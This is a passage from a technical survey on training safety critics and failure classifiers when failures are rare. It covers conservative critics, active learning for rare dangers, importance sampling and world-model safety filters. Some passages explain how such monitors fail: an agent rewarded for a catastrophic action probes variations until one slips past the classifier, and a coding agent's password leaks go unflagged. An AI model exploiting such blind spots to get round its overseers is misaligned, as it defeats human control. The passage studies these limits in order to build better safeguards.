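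| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After pass 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After pass 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| After pass 3 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| After pass 4 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

In the first pass, only the move from state 4 leads directly to a failure, so it gets a value of 1. In the second, the move from state 3 gets 0.9 × 1, because it leads to state 4. After four passes, one label has produced warnings along the whole corridor, which get stronger closer to the failure.

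The recursion can also carry a warning from one recording to another. Suppose a second robot enters through a side door at state 3, turns back and leaves unharmed. A fixed window would mark all its steps as safe. The recursion assigns some danger to entering by the side door, as long as the policy sometimes turns right at state 3. Mistakes spread the same way, so if the critic is wrong about state 3, it will be wrong about every route that leads there.

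The value at state 1 is 0.729, even though a robot that always moves right is certain to fall. The value is not a probability of failure, because it also depends on how soon the failure would come. A small discount factor makes the gap between the value and the probability large. Srinivasan and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.7 in most of their experiments and by default blocked actions with values above 0.1. By their way of counting steps, a certain failure six steps away has a value of 0.12, so the critic blocks the action. At seven steps the value is 0.08, and the critic allows it. The discount factor therefore acts like a fear radius, except that the value falls gradually with distance from the failure instead of dropping at a fixed cutoff.

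*EigenSafe* (2025) also objects that the scores from two other common types of critic don't correspond to the probability of staying safe. It argues that a well-calibrated critic would allow a more precise trade-off between safety and performance, with less needless caution.

### Why the critic has to see failures first

If the training data contain no failures, a critic that outputs zero for every action satisfies the recursion, since every target is 0.9 × 0, but it would approve any action. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore begin with a pre-training phase in which the agent can fail without serious harm. Some other researchers train critics inside world models for the same reason. During pre-training, the algorithm rewards varied behavior, so the agent runs into failures. It also favors actions that score just below the danger threshold, because those are the most informative about where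 the boundary lies.

The agent then moves on to a harder task, using the critic to discard any proposed action that scores above a threshold. If no actions are left, it takes the one with the lowest score. In simulation, a four-legged robot that had learned to walk at 0.3 meters per second used the critic while learning to walk at 0.4. It fell in about 5% of its attempts, about a third as often as a robot without the critic. In a navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the agent failed 1% of the time. It took the long way around with a threshold of 0.05 and crossed the bridge with a threshold of 0.2.

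These critics learned from far more than a handful of failures. Pre-training took 500,000 steps for the walking robot and a million for a robot hand that had to rotate a cube. The experiments show that what a critic learns from failures can transfer to a harder version of the task, but not how few failures would be enough.

Srinivasan and colleagues also prove that the filter keeps the discounted probability of failure below the threshold. The proof assumes that the critic is exactly right about everything it has experienced, that pre-training covered every state and action the agent will meet later, and that every safe state offers a safe action. It also assumes that any action that can cause a failure does so with a probability above the threshold. They say the experiments don't rely on these assumptions. The coverage assumption rules out unfamiliar situations, where a critic is most likely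 to be wrong. They leave those situations to future work.

### Raising the estimate for unfamiliar actions

The corridor recording contains no moves to the left, so the critic's danger score for moving left at state 4 is whatever the network happens to produce. A score that is too high blocks a useful action, while one that is too low lets the robot try something dangerous. Choosing actions for their low scores makes the robot more likely to pick ones whose danger is underestimated. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* that a critic will underestimate the danger if it looks for the least dangerous of all possible actions, including ones that aren't in the data.

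Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, make the critic err in the other direction. They add a term to the training loss:

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim \text{data}}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Q(s,a) - T)^2\big]$$

The last term is the usual squared error, with $T$ as the target from the recursion. The part in large parentheses lowers the failure estimates for actions in the data and raises them for actions the current policy would take. The two effects cancel for an action that is equally common in both. An action that is common under the current policy but rare in the data gets a higher failure estimate.

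If the critic were a simple table with one entry for each state and action, minimizing this loss would set each entry to

$$Q(s,a) = T + \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\beta(a \mid s)} - 1\right)$$

where $\beta$ is the action's share of the recorded choices in that state. With $\alpha = 0.5$, an action that makes up 20% of the data and 30% of the policy's choices gets 0.25 added to its estimate. An action that makes up 50% of the data and 10% of the policy's choices has 0.4 subtracted. That could well be a dangerous action that the agent has learned to avoid. The estimates are too high on average over the policy's own choices, but the estimate for a particular action can still be too low. The table is only a rough guide to what a neural network does, though. Bharadhwaj and colleagues got nearly the same performance with $\alpha$ at 0.05, 0.5 and 5.

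They also prove a limit on the chance of failure per episode after each policy update. With high probability, it is at most

$$\chi + \zeta + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_C\sqrt{2\delta}}{1-\gamma} - \Delta\right)$$

Here $\chi$ is the failure rate the developer will tolerate and $\zeta$ is the error from measuring the current failure rate on a limited sample. $\Delta$ is the critic's average overestimate, $\delta$ limits how far one update can move the policy, and $\epsilon_C$ measures how much the new policy's choices could change the risk in the worst state. The proof assumes that the overestimate is positive and that the agent always finds an action that passes the filter.

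Smaller policy updates and a more pessimistic critic both lower the limit, as they should. But with the settings in the experiments, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the theorem guarantees nothing in advance. The fraction inside the parentheses is about $14\,\epsilon_C$ at these settings. Nobody can calculate $\epsilon_C$ before the update, so Bharadhwaj and colleagues use its worst-case value of 2, which makes the fraction 28. The critic would have to overestimate by 28 to cancel it, but they cap its estimates at 1.

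The experiments are better evidence. In five simulated tasks, including a robot arm pushing a block and a four-legged robot walking, the method cut the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier safe-exploration methods. Even with the tolerated rate set to zero, there were still "quite a few" failures, which Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute mainly to the critic's errors early in training. Average failures fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes.

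A small amount of labeled data can replace some of those early failures. In a task where a simulated car has to avoid traps, Bharadhwaj and colleagues gave the critic 1,000 steps, each labeled by whether the car was in a trap. This significantly lowered the failure rate. The car fails only after spending 25 steps in traps, so the labels marked danger well before failure.

Estimates can also be too optimistic when a failure ends the recording. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) studies contrastive reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns which actions lead to a goal by comparing the futures that followed them with other futures. Suppose one action always leads to the goal, and another leads there half the time and kills the agent the other half. Death leaves no later states to compare, so the two actions look equally good among the futures that remain. The paper's method corrects this by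 also tracking how much of the future each action removes.

### Needless caution and outdated estimates

Bharadhwaj and colleagues note that if the critic overestimates danger too much, no action passes the filter and the agent stops, which prevents failures but makes the critic useless. They therefore let the agent consider up to 100 actions and, if none passes, take the one with the lowest score. This keeps the agent moving but breaks an assumption of their proof. Stricter limits also slowed learning of the task. In Srinivasan and colleagues' cube task, the agent with the critic dropped the cube least often, but the agent without it was better at rotating the cube.

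Lipton, Srinivasan, Bharadhwaj and their colleagues mainly judge a critic by how often the agent fails while using it. This makes the results harder to interpret, because a lower failure rate could mean that the critic recognizes danger or that it makes the agent more cautious in general. The reward figures help separate these explanations, but the critic's miss and false-alarm rates would do so more directly.

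The estimates also depend on the policy. In the corridor, moving right at state 3 has a value of 0.9 if the robot always keeps going, but zero if it always turns back at state 4. A critic trained on a robot that turns back would give one that keeps going no warning until the final step. Srinivasan and colleagues deal with this by training the critic mainly on recent runs by the current, filtered policy. A developer who updates the agent but keeps the old critic loses that protection.

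Keswani and colleagues use a definition that doesn't depend on one policy. Their critic estimates

$$V^*(s) = \min_{\pi}\,\max_{t}\; h(s_t)$$

where $h$ is positive when a state violates the safety rule. The formula takes the worst moment on the path ahead, assuming that the agent follows the best possible policy from now on. In the corridor, states 1 to 4 are all safe because the robot can still turn around, and the only dangerous action is moving right at state 4. That remains true when the policy changes, but the warning comes at the last moment, and a clumsy robot might fall anyway.

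To avoid underestimating danger, Keswani and colleagues search for the best action only among those in the data. Their method stayed within the allowed number of violations on every benchmark task they tried. In the corridor, though, the data contain only moves to the right, so failure would look unavoidable from all four states. Recording a robot that turns back at state 4 and stays safe would fix this without another failure.

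## Which cases should people label when failures are rare?

Classifiers and critics both depend on someone to mark the failures, and a log usually holds far more cases than people have time to read. Suppose a coding agent has taken a million actions, 100 of them dangerous, and the company's security engineers have time to label 1,000. If they choose at random, the chance that they find even one failure is

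$$1-(1-p)^n = 1-(1-0.0001)^{1000} \approx 0.095$$

where $p$ is the base rate and $n$ the number of labels. The engineers would need about 30,000 labels for a 95% chance of finding one failure, and 100,000 to find ten on average. At 30 seconds per label, 100,000 labels would take one engineer about five months of full-time work.

*Active learning* uses a classifier to choose which cases to label, with the aim of making better use of the labels. The engineers label a small batch, train a classifier on it and use the classifier to score the rest of the log, called the *pool*. A selection rule picks the next batch based on the scores, the engineers label it, and the cycle repeats until the labeling budget runs out.

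### Uncertainty sampling needs some failures first

The most common rule is *uncertainty sampling*, which picks the cases with scores closest to 0.5. Labeling an action that the classifier scored 0.99 will probably just confirm the score, so a label on an action at 0.5 is more likely to move the decision boundary.

Labeling the actions scored closest to 0.5 only makes sense once the classifier has seen both classes. If the first batch contains no failures, the classifier has nothing to separate, and a score near 0.5 doesn't mean an action is close to being dangerous. Even with a few failures labeled, the 0.5 mark can still be in the wrong place. Suppose the classifier ranks the million actions by danger, all 100 failures are in the top 500, and the score crosses 0.5 at rank 5,000. The ranking is excellent, but the 100 actions closest to 0.5 are all safe. Zhang, Katz-Samuels and Nowak (2022),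 in *GALAXY*, prove that in the worst case a batch chosen this way contains no members of the rare class.

Attenberg and Provost argued in *Why Label When You Can Search?* (2010) that when one class is extremely rare, people should search for examples of it instead of labeling the cases a selection rule picks. The engineers could search the log for commands that delete files, or work backward from complaints and incident reports. An hour of searching takes more work than labeling one case, but it may turn up more failures than labeling thousands would.

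Uncertainty sampling works well when failures are rare but not extremely rare. Combes, Coeurjolly and Derville (2026), in *Active Learning under Simulated Class Imbalance and Label Shift*, tested it on a pool of 4,300 photographs of potato leaves, 5% of which showed disease. They labeled 86 images per round for ten rounds. Uncertainty sampling found about three quarters of the 215 diseased images, while choosing the same number of images at random would find about 43. The resulting model had nearly three times the F1 score of one trained on randomly chosen images.

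At a base rate of 5%, though, a random first batch of 86 contains about four failures and has only about a 1% chance of containing none. If 1 case in 10,000 were a failure, the batch would have less than a 1% chance of containing any. Combes and colleagues' rule also averaged the uncertainty over all the pixels in an image. This tends to favor images with large defects over images with small ones, which would matter for safety.

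### Rules built for rare classes

GALAXY, the method in Zhang, Katz-Samuels and Nowak's paper, selects cases near the point where the ranking switches from failures to safe cases, even if that point is far from the 0.5 mark. It starts with one labeled failure and one labeled safe case, then selects the case halfway between them for labeling. If that case is safe, the switch must be higher up, so GALAXY next selects the middle of the upper half. Finding the switch among 10,000 cases this way takes only about 14 labels. GALAXY uses the rest of the batch to label cases on either side of the switch. An imperfect classifier produces a ranking with several switches, and GALAXY selects cases around each one it finds.

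This makes GALAXY sensitive to labeling mistakes, because one wrong label looks like another switch. The people labeling also can't work in parallel, since each answer determines the next question. DIRECT, which Nuggehalli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) present in *Improved Algorithm for Deep Active Learning under Imbalance via Optimal Separation*, fixes both problems by looking for a single best cutoff. With cases ranked from most to least dangerous, it looks for the position $j$ that maximizes

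$$(\text{failures in the top } j) - (\text{safe cases in the top } j)$$

Half of each round's labels go to random cases in the range that could still contain the cutoff that makes the fewest mistakes, and the other half go to the cases closest to the estimated cutoff. The range shrinks as the labels come in.

Zaher, Buisson and Joly (2026), in *Positive-First Most Ambiguous*, designed a rule for people searching a large image collection for something rare, such as a plant species. The user supplies one example and five non-examples, then labels ten images at a time. If $f(x)$ is the classifier's score for image $x$, the rule picks the images with the highest values of

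$$\begin{cases} 1-|0.5-f(x)| & \text{if } f(x)\geq 0.5 \\ f(x) & \text{if } f(x)<0.5 \end{cases}$$

The rule first picks images with scores just above 0.5, then those with higher scores. It picks images below 0.5 only if there aren't enough above it to fill the batch. So most of the images the user sees probably belong to the rare class, but the rule avoids near copies of examples the classifier already recognizes easily.

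*Active Learning with Foundation Model Priors* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a *foundation model*, a large model pretrained on broad data, to estimate class probabilities for every case in the pool without any labels. The method, PriorAL, multiplies these by the probabilities from the small classifier being trained and rescales the products to add up to 1. If the combined estimate has low uncertainty, PriorAL adds the case to the training set with the foundation model's label, and nobody checks it. People label the remaining cases on which the small classifier is least certain.

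PriorAL's weighting by class size could cause trouble when failures are very rare. Before sorting the cases, PriorAL multiplies each case's uncertainty by the size of the class that the foundation model assigned, relative to the largest class. This helped in Zhang, Li and colleagues' tests, where the rarest class was at most about 100 times smaller than the largest. But if failures are 1 in 10,000 and the foundation model has a false-alarm rate of 1%, the cases it flags make up about 1% of the pool. Their uncertainty shrinks by a factor of about 100, so most of them would probably skip human review and enter the training set as failures, although about 99% of them are safe.

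The researchers tested all four rules on ordinary image and text datasets, often after deliberately making some classes rare. The table uses *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracies on each class, so with two classes, a classifier that labels everything "safe" scores only 50%.

| Rule | Most extreme imbalance tested | Example of a result |
|---|---|---|
| GALAXY | 1 to 99 | 92% balanced accuracy on house-number digits after 1,700 labels, while the next-best rule needed 2,500 |
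| DIRECT | 1 to 99 with two classes, about 1 to 22,000 with 14 | Over 80% fewer labels than random labeling on the same digits |
| Positive-first, most ambiguous | About 1 to 100,000 | Found 95% of the visual varieties in each class after 250 labels, compared with 11% for random labeling |
| PriorAL | 1 to 100 | 68% balanced accuracy on the pool after 5,000 labels, compared with 44% for random labeling |

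GALAXY's experiments used 100 labels per round, up to 5,000 in total. The digits in the first two rows were not very rare, making up about 7% of the images. Nuggehalli and colleagues also tested a class that made up 1% of the images, and deliberately made a fifth of all labels wrong. The older methods did worse than choosing images to label at random, while DIRECT needed over 60% fewer labels than random choice. With no wrong labels, GALAXY did slightly better than DIRECT on that task.

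Other groups got less encouraging results. Zhang, Li and colleagues ran DIRECT on five text datasets without labeling errors, and on four of them it did worse than labeling randomly chosen examples. On one dataset, where the task was to classify questions by type, DIRECT reached 65% balanced accuracy with 10% of the pool labeled, while random selection reached 82%. Combes and colleagues adapted GALAXY to mark defects in images. Their version did worse than random selection in half of the configurations they tested, and helped mainly when defects were rare. They suspect the cause of the poor results was either GALAXY's class balancing or their own adaptation.

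The positive-first rule shows the most impressive gain over random labeling, but little of that gain comes from the rule itself. Zaher and colleagues divided the images of each class into up to 32 visually similar groups and measured the share of groups from which the user had seen an example. On the dataset in the table, their rule reached 95% and ordinary uncertainty sampling reached 90%. On a collection of plant photographs, which contained the rarest classes, both rules reached about 68%. Both started with a real example and used features from a strong pretrained image model, which probably explains most of their advantage over random labeling.

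Much of PriorAL's result also comes from pretraining. The small classifier reached 67% on the same images when it learned from the foundation model's labels alone, so 5,000 human labels added less than one percentage point. On a long-tailed version of the question dataset, the foundation model's labels alone gave only 43%. PriorAL reached 87% there with about 220 human labels, compared with 84% for random labeling and 89% for an older rule that uses no foundation model.

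For a company with 100 failures among a million actions, finding the first failure therefore probably matters more than choosing among these rules. GALAXY and the positive-first rule both require a labeled failure to start. The engineers could search for one, then use uncertainty sampling or the positive-first rule to look for others like it.

### Labeling dangerous states that nobody visits

All these rules pick from a log, so they can't pick a state the agent has never reached. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) has people label imagined states instead. Its method, ReQueST, first learns a model of how the environment responds to actions, then uses the model to generate trajectories (sequences of states and actions). A person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. These labels train a classifier, whose output becomes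 the agent's reward.

To choose a trajectory $\tau$, ReQueST maximizes

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

where $p(\tau)$ is how plausible the trajectory is according to the learned model, and $\lambda$ sets how much plausibility counts. The *acquisition function* $J$ estimates how useful the labels would be. Reddy and colleagues use four of them, each of which produces its own trajectories:

- The first looks for disagreement among several classifiers that started training from different random values.
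- The second looks for the highest predicted reward, in order to catch behavior that the classifier wrongly rates as good.
- The third looks for the lowest predicted reward, which adds unsafe examples and checks whether the classifier has the right idea of danger.
- The last looks for trajectories unlike any that the person has already labeled.

In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal on a flat map without entering a trap in the upper right corner. During training it started in the lower left, so it almost never came near the trap. In the test it started in the upper right, with the trap between it and the goal. A program that knew the correct labels supplied them in place of a person. ReQueST's classifier learned to recognize every unsafe state, and the agent never entered the trap. Two comparison methods could get labels only for states the agent reached, so they learned nothing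 about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

The second acquisition function was useful early on. The first demonstrations led from the lower left up to the goal, so the classifier wrongly predicted that going further up and to the right would be better still. ReQueST therefore queried the upper right corner, and the labels corrected the mistake before the agent acted on it.

Reddy and colleagues designed this task to suit their method. They set $\lambda$ to zero, which let ReQueST query any point on the map, and a two-dimensional map has few places where a trap could be missed. When the agent started from the same place in training and testing, the comparison methods did as well or better. In a car-racing game with images, realistic trajectories worked best, partly because people would find unrealistic ones hard to judge. Searching for low rewards mattered most in that game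 because it supplied examples of the car leaving the road.

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested ReQueST with real people. The agent had to collect apples in a three-dimensional arena without falling off the edge or, in another version, without touching certain blocks. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena as safely as they could, which provided the data for the learned model. Two labeling rounds then took 10 hours. In the first, a contractor watched 500 short clips of random imagined behavior and drew a curve for each showing how good or bad each moment was. The second used 200 clips, half chosen for high predicted reward and half for low.

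In the version with the edge, this process caused 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training than ordinary reinforcement learning. Most of the remaining falls were the contractors' own mistakes while exploring. The agent made very few safety errors afterward, and it collected two of the three apples on average. Leaving the contractors' accidents out of the training data made no significant difference to its safety. This is plausible because the contractors gave low marks for approaching the edge, so the classifier could learn to do the same without an example of a fall.

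ReQueST therefore moves most of the human work from labeling to training the model on how the world behaves. Reddy and colleagues point out that developers could reuse the same model for other tasks. But people can't label a kind of failure that the model can't generate, and the same limit applies to automated searches for failures in a simulator.

### Labeling by blocking

In *Trial without Error*, a person watched an agent play Pong and blocked each catastrophic action before it took effect. The blocked actions became labeled examples for training the classifier that later took over from the person.

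About four hours of supervision per game were enough to prevent every catastrophe when the catastrophes were simple to recognize. When they were more complex, the classifier prevented some but not all of them, because the agent found situations that the classifier misjudged. This problem is hard for any blocker to avoid, because if a catastrophic action earns a reward, a learning agent will keep trying variations of it until one gets past the classifier.

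The researchers concluded that the approach would need an infeasible amount of human labor in more challenging environments. A rough calculation shows why. If a person needs $t$ seconds to judge an action and the classifier needs $N$ failures to learn from, the person has to watch for about

$$\frac{tN}{p}$$

seconds. With one second per action and 50 failures, that comes to about 140 hours at a base rate of 1 in 10,000. At 1 in a million it is nearly 14,000 hours, or about seven years of full-time work.

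### Failures that the classifier scores as safe

The rules for rare classes all use the current classifier to choose which cases people label. Suppose the coding agent's dangerous actions include 80 deletions and 20 subtle password leaks, and all the failures labeled so far are deletions. The classifier may give the leaks a score of 0.01, which puts them among hundreds of thousands of safe actions. The engineers can label for weeks and get very good at finding deletions without seeing any leaks.

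Some of the improvements to these rules make this blind spot worse. GALAXY labels cases around every switch it finds, so labeling one leak deep among the safe actions would lead it to label nearby cases too. Nuggehalli and colleagues consider such cases misclassified outliers that waste labels, so they designed DIRECT to avoid them. The positive-first rule wouldn't reach them until it had run out of higher-scoring cases. PriorAL could do the most damage. If the foundation model and the small classifier both confidently rate a leak as safe, the leak enters the training set as a safe example, and the next classifier learns the same mistake. Positive-unlabeled learning would at least leave the leak unlabeled.

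The evidence is mixed on whether choosing cases for their variety works better than choosing them by their scores. *Core-set sampling* picks cases that are as different as possible from those already labeled. It did about as well as uncertainty sampling in Combes and colleagues' experiment with 5% diseased leaves. In Zaher and colleagues' experiment, where half of the classes made up less than 0.56% of the images, it found examples from only 9% of the visual groups, fewer than random labeling did. When failures are that rare, most of the variety in a log comes from the safe cases.

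The engineers could also use some of their labels on actions that the classifier scores as safe. If they pick 1,000 of these at random, they have about a 2% chance of finding one of the 20 leaks. Knowledge of the system can improve those odds a lot. If all 20 leaks are among the 50,000 actions that had access to passwords, 1,000 random labels from that group have a 33% chance of finding one. Choosing this group doesn't depend on the classifier, but somebody has to suspect that passwords are a risk.

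## Can simulators and world models supply the missing failures?

A simulator can produce failures that aren't in any log, without hurting anyone. Because it tracks the exact position of every object, a simple rule can label each crash. But a driving system that crashes once in 10,000 drives needs about a million simulated drives to produce 100 crashes. Those crashes are also useful only if the same situations would be dangerous on a real road. Researchers have greatly reduced the number of drives needed. Making the failures realistic is harder, especially when the simulator has to be learned from data because nobody can write it by hand.

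### Sampling dangerous conditions more often

Suppose rain falls on 1% of drives, and the car crashes in 1% of rainy drives and never in dry weather. The true crash rate is 1 in 10,000. A developer who simulates 1,000 ordinary drives gets about ten rainy ones and has a 90% chance of seeing no crash. If the developer makes it rain in 90% of the simulations, 1,000 drives contain about nine crashes. That rate is far higher than the true one, so each crash must be given less weight when estimating the true rate.

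*Importance sampling* makes this correction. It weights each simulated drive by how likely its conditions are in reality, divided by how likely they are in the test:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,c_i$$

$x_i$ stands for the conditions of drive $i$, $p$ is their real probability, $q$ is their probability in the test, and $c_i$ is 1 if the car crashes and 0 otherwise. A rainy drive gets a weight of 0.01/0.9, or 1/90. The weights of the nine crashes add up to 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 drives gives the correct crash rate of 1 in 10,000. A classifier trained on these drives needs the same correction.

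Now suppose the car also crashes in 1 of every 10,000 dry drives because low sun blinds its camera. Dry drives are so common that this doubles the true crash rate to about 2 in 10,000. The developer still thinks only rain is dangerous and includes just 100 dry drives in the test. There is a 99% chance that none of them crashes, and the estimate then comes out near 1 in 10,000, half the true rate. In the other 1% of tests, a single dry crash with a weight of 9.9 raises the estimate to about 1 in 100, 50 times too high. The estimates are right on average, but hardly any of them is close to the true rate, and their variance is about five times that of ordinary random testing. If the developer simulates no dry drives, even the average is wrong, because the method requires $q$ to be above zero wherever a crash can happen.

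*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2018) shows that the variance is lowest when $q(x)$ is proportional to $p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$, where $f(x)$ is the true chance of failure under conditions $x$. In the sun glare example, it would then rain in only 9% of the simulated drives. But choosing $q$ this way requires knowing $f$, and a developer who knew $f$ would have little need for the test.

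### Learning from agents that fail more often

Uesato and colleagues therefore train a neural network to predict $f$. Their hardest case was a simulated humanoid that had to stand without falling from a random starting pose. After about 300,000 episodes of training, it fell roughly once every 110,000 episodes. At that rate, collecting even 50 falls to learn from would take about 5.5 million episodes.

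Their solution, the *continuation approach*, is to learn from related agents that fail more often. Earlier versions of the humanoid fell far more often, and the training run had already recorded each starting pose and its outcome. Given a pose, the stage of training and the amount of random exploration, the network predicts the chance of a fall. Its predictions can be far too high or too low for the final agent and still be useful, because multiplying them all by the same constant changes neither the ranking of the poses nor the distribution $q$.

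*Failure search* means looking for a single failure in as few runs as possible. The algorithm draws a batch of random poses, runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats until the agent falls. To estimate the failure rate instead, it samples poses using the formula above and applies the weights. Uesato and colleagues tested both on the humanoid and on a simulated car, where the starting condition was the shape of the track and a failure was hitting a wall.

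| Episodes needed | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, with random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the failure rate within a factor of 3, with random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the failure rate within a factor of 3, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The median saving in the search for failures, over five agents, was 198-fold for the car and 3,100-fold for the humanoid. The saving in estimating the failure rate was only 14-fold and 34-fold. Estimating the rate is harder because a search can stop at the first failure, but an estimate has to cover every kind of failure that contributes much to the total. Uesato and colleagues could check their estimates by running the simulated humanoid for another 20 million episodes to measure its true failure rate, which developers of a physical robot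 couldn't do.

The search could also supply training data for a safety classifier. At 33 episodes per failure, 1,000 labeled falls would take about 33,000 episodes instead of 110 million. Many of these falls might be alike, though, since the search keeps returning to the poses with the highest predicted risk.

The approach assumes that weak and strong agents fail in similar ways, and Uesato and colleagues say it isn't sufficient when they don't. Their test of a simpler method shows how failures can change during training. They retested the agent on the exact starting conditions that had caused failures in training. This often found a failure faster than random testing, but it found none on one of the five humanoids, because the agent had learned to handle those poses while still falling from others. The network did better because it could generalize to new poses.

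The assumption seems weakest for failures that take skill. A weak coding agent may never manage to get around an access control, so its record can't be used to predict when a stronger agent would. If random tests are run alongside the guided ones, then even with a bad predictor, finding a failure should take at most twice as many tests as random testing alone, but random tests rarely find rare failures.

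### Letting the traffic cause the accident

Choosing the starting conditions gives little control over a danger that develops during the drive, such as a car cutting in just as another one brakes. *Adaptive stress testing* trains a second system to control the surroundings at every step, including other vehicles, pedestrians and sensor noise, and rewards it for causing a failure. As Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023) explain in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, the second system receives a large penalty if time runs out without a failure. It also receives a penalty at each step, which is larger for less likely events. If this per-step penalty is the negative logarithm of the event's probability, the penalties add up to the negative log probability of the whole sequence, so the best strategy is to find the most probable path to a failure. Without the per-step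 penalty, the second system could make every nearby car swerve into the one under test.

The method must be able to reset the simulator, advance it and check for a failure, but it needs no access to the internals of the simulator or the driving system. It also needs a probability for every event, which is hard to supply when the events are decisions such as changing lanes and each driver's decision depends on the others.

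Du and Driggs-Campbell replaced the probabilities with human judgment. People labeled individual moments of simulated drives as dangerous or not, and a classifier trained on their labels then guided the search. At each step before a failure, the reward is

$$(1-\sigma^2)\,\beta\mu + \sigma^2 h$$

where $\mu$ is the classifier's average danger score over repeated runs, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of those scores, $\beta$ is a scaling constant, and $h$ is a simple measure based on the distance to the car ahead. When the classifier's scores vary a lot between runs, the distance measure counts for more.

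The tests used a driving policy on a simulated three-lane highway, with the search controlling the eight nearest cars. Searches guided by the classifier found collisions preceded by more unsafe driving than those found by searches guided by distance alone. In one of the two starting situations, the median share of moments judged unsafe by a separate set of safe-driving formulas rose from 21% to 32%. Each crash therefore supplies more dangerous moments for training a safety classifier. But because the reward no longer depends on probability, the search may favor crashes that would almost never happen. It also favors dangers that people already recognize.

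### Learning the simulator from camera images

All of these searches need a simulator that reproduces the failure. Engineers can write one for cars on a highway, but simulating how candy slides out of a half-open bag is much harder. A world model learns such behavior from recordings. ReQueST used one to generate situations for people to label, and *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) uses one to train a safety critic.

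Their *latent safety filter* has three learned parts. The world model compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, called the *latent state*, and predicts the next latent state from the current one and the robot's action. A small classifier, trained on labeled images, detects from the latent state whether a failure is visible. The critic then learns from sequences of predicted states that start from recorded images. Like Keswani and colleagues' critic, it estimates how bad the worst moment ahead would be if the robot acted as safely as possible from now on. The trial and error takes place inside the world model, so training the critic causes no real failures.

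In use, the world model predicts the result of the robot's next action. If the critic's safety value for that predicted state is above a threshold, the robot takes the action. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the safest action it can find.

The critic can warn of a failure well before the classifier detects one. In one simulated task, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking them over. In a sequence that ended in failure, the critic marked the situation as hopeless at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, while the classifier marked a failure only at step 28, when they were lying down. Over 50 attempts, the filter reduced the share of attempts with a fallen red block from 36% to 20% and raised the success rate from 64% to 80%. A critic that used Srinivasan and colleagues' recursion on the same world model reduced falls to 28%. A stricter threshold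 reduced them to 22% but left 70% of the attempts unfinished.

Nakamura and colleagues also tested the filter on a physical robot arm that picked up an open bag of Skittles. They trained the world model on 1,300 recordings: 1,000 of random movements, 150 of careful grasps and 150 of grasps that spilled candy. They then trained the arm to lift the bag by its closed end while the opening was sealed, so it never learned that lifting an open bag this way spills candy. With the seal removed, the arm spilled candy in 11 of 15 attempts without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four spills were of a single Skittle. The filter didn't hinder a well-trained arm, which spilled one Skittle in 15 attempts both with and without it.

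The filter still needed real failures. Nakamura and colleagues point out that the filter can protect only against outcomes the world model can predict, so some of the training data must be unsafe. Collecting 150 spills was easy because spilled candy does little harm, unlike most catastrophes.

The filter also worked in some new conditions but not others. It still prevented spills when the researchers changed the color of the Skittles bag or covered the table with a black cloth. It failed on two of three varieties of M&M's, which come in stiffer bags. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the pretrained image model recognized the new bags as similar, but the world model had no way to learn how a stiffer bag moves.

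### When the world model predicts a safe outcome by mistake

An error in a world model can make the filter too cautious or too permissive. When Nakamura and colleagues trained a world model on a simulated car that only drove straight or turned left, the filter treated every state that required a right turn as certain to end in failure. Being too permissive is worse, because, as *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes, an inaccurate prediction can make an unsafe action look acceptable.

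Such predictions can look realistic. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) defines "hallucination" as output that is visually plausible but no longer matches reality. The error can enter when the model compresses an image, when it predicts the next latent state, or when it turns a latent state back into an image, and an early error grows in the later stages. The first two sources of error matter most for a latent safety filter, because it doesn't need to turn its predictions back into images.

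In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on recordings of a simulated car that never entered a forbidden rectangle. When given actions that would drive the car into the rectangle, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place on the map. A critic trained on such predictions learns to rate driving into the rectangle as safe. As with other critics, choosing the action rated safest then favors these mistakes.

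Their remedy treats high uncertainty as another kind of failure. They train five or ten small networks to predict the next latent state, each starting from different random parameters. The networks tend to agree on familiar transitions and disagree on unfamiliar ones. Each network also estimates how noisy the outcome is, which lets Seo and colleagues separate disagreement from ordinary randomness. If $\ell$ is the failure classifier's score, which is negative for failures, and $u$ is the disagreement, the critic trains on

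$$\min\{\,\ell,\ \kappa(\epsilon-u)\,\}$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. The score becomes negative if the classifier marks a failure or if the disagreement exceeds $\epsilon$. The critic therefore learns to avoid actions that lead toward unfamiliar states, even several steps in advance.

Seo and colleagues set $\epsilon$ using recordings held out of training. In their simulations, at least 95% of new ordinary recordings should stay below it for at least 95% of their steps. This calibration limits false alarms on familiar behavior but does not measure how many hallucinations the filter catches.

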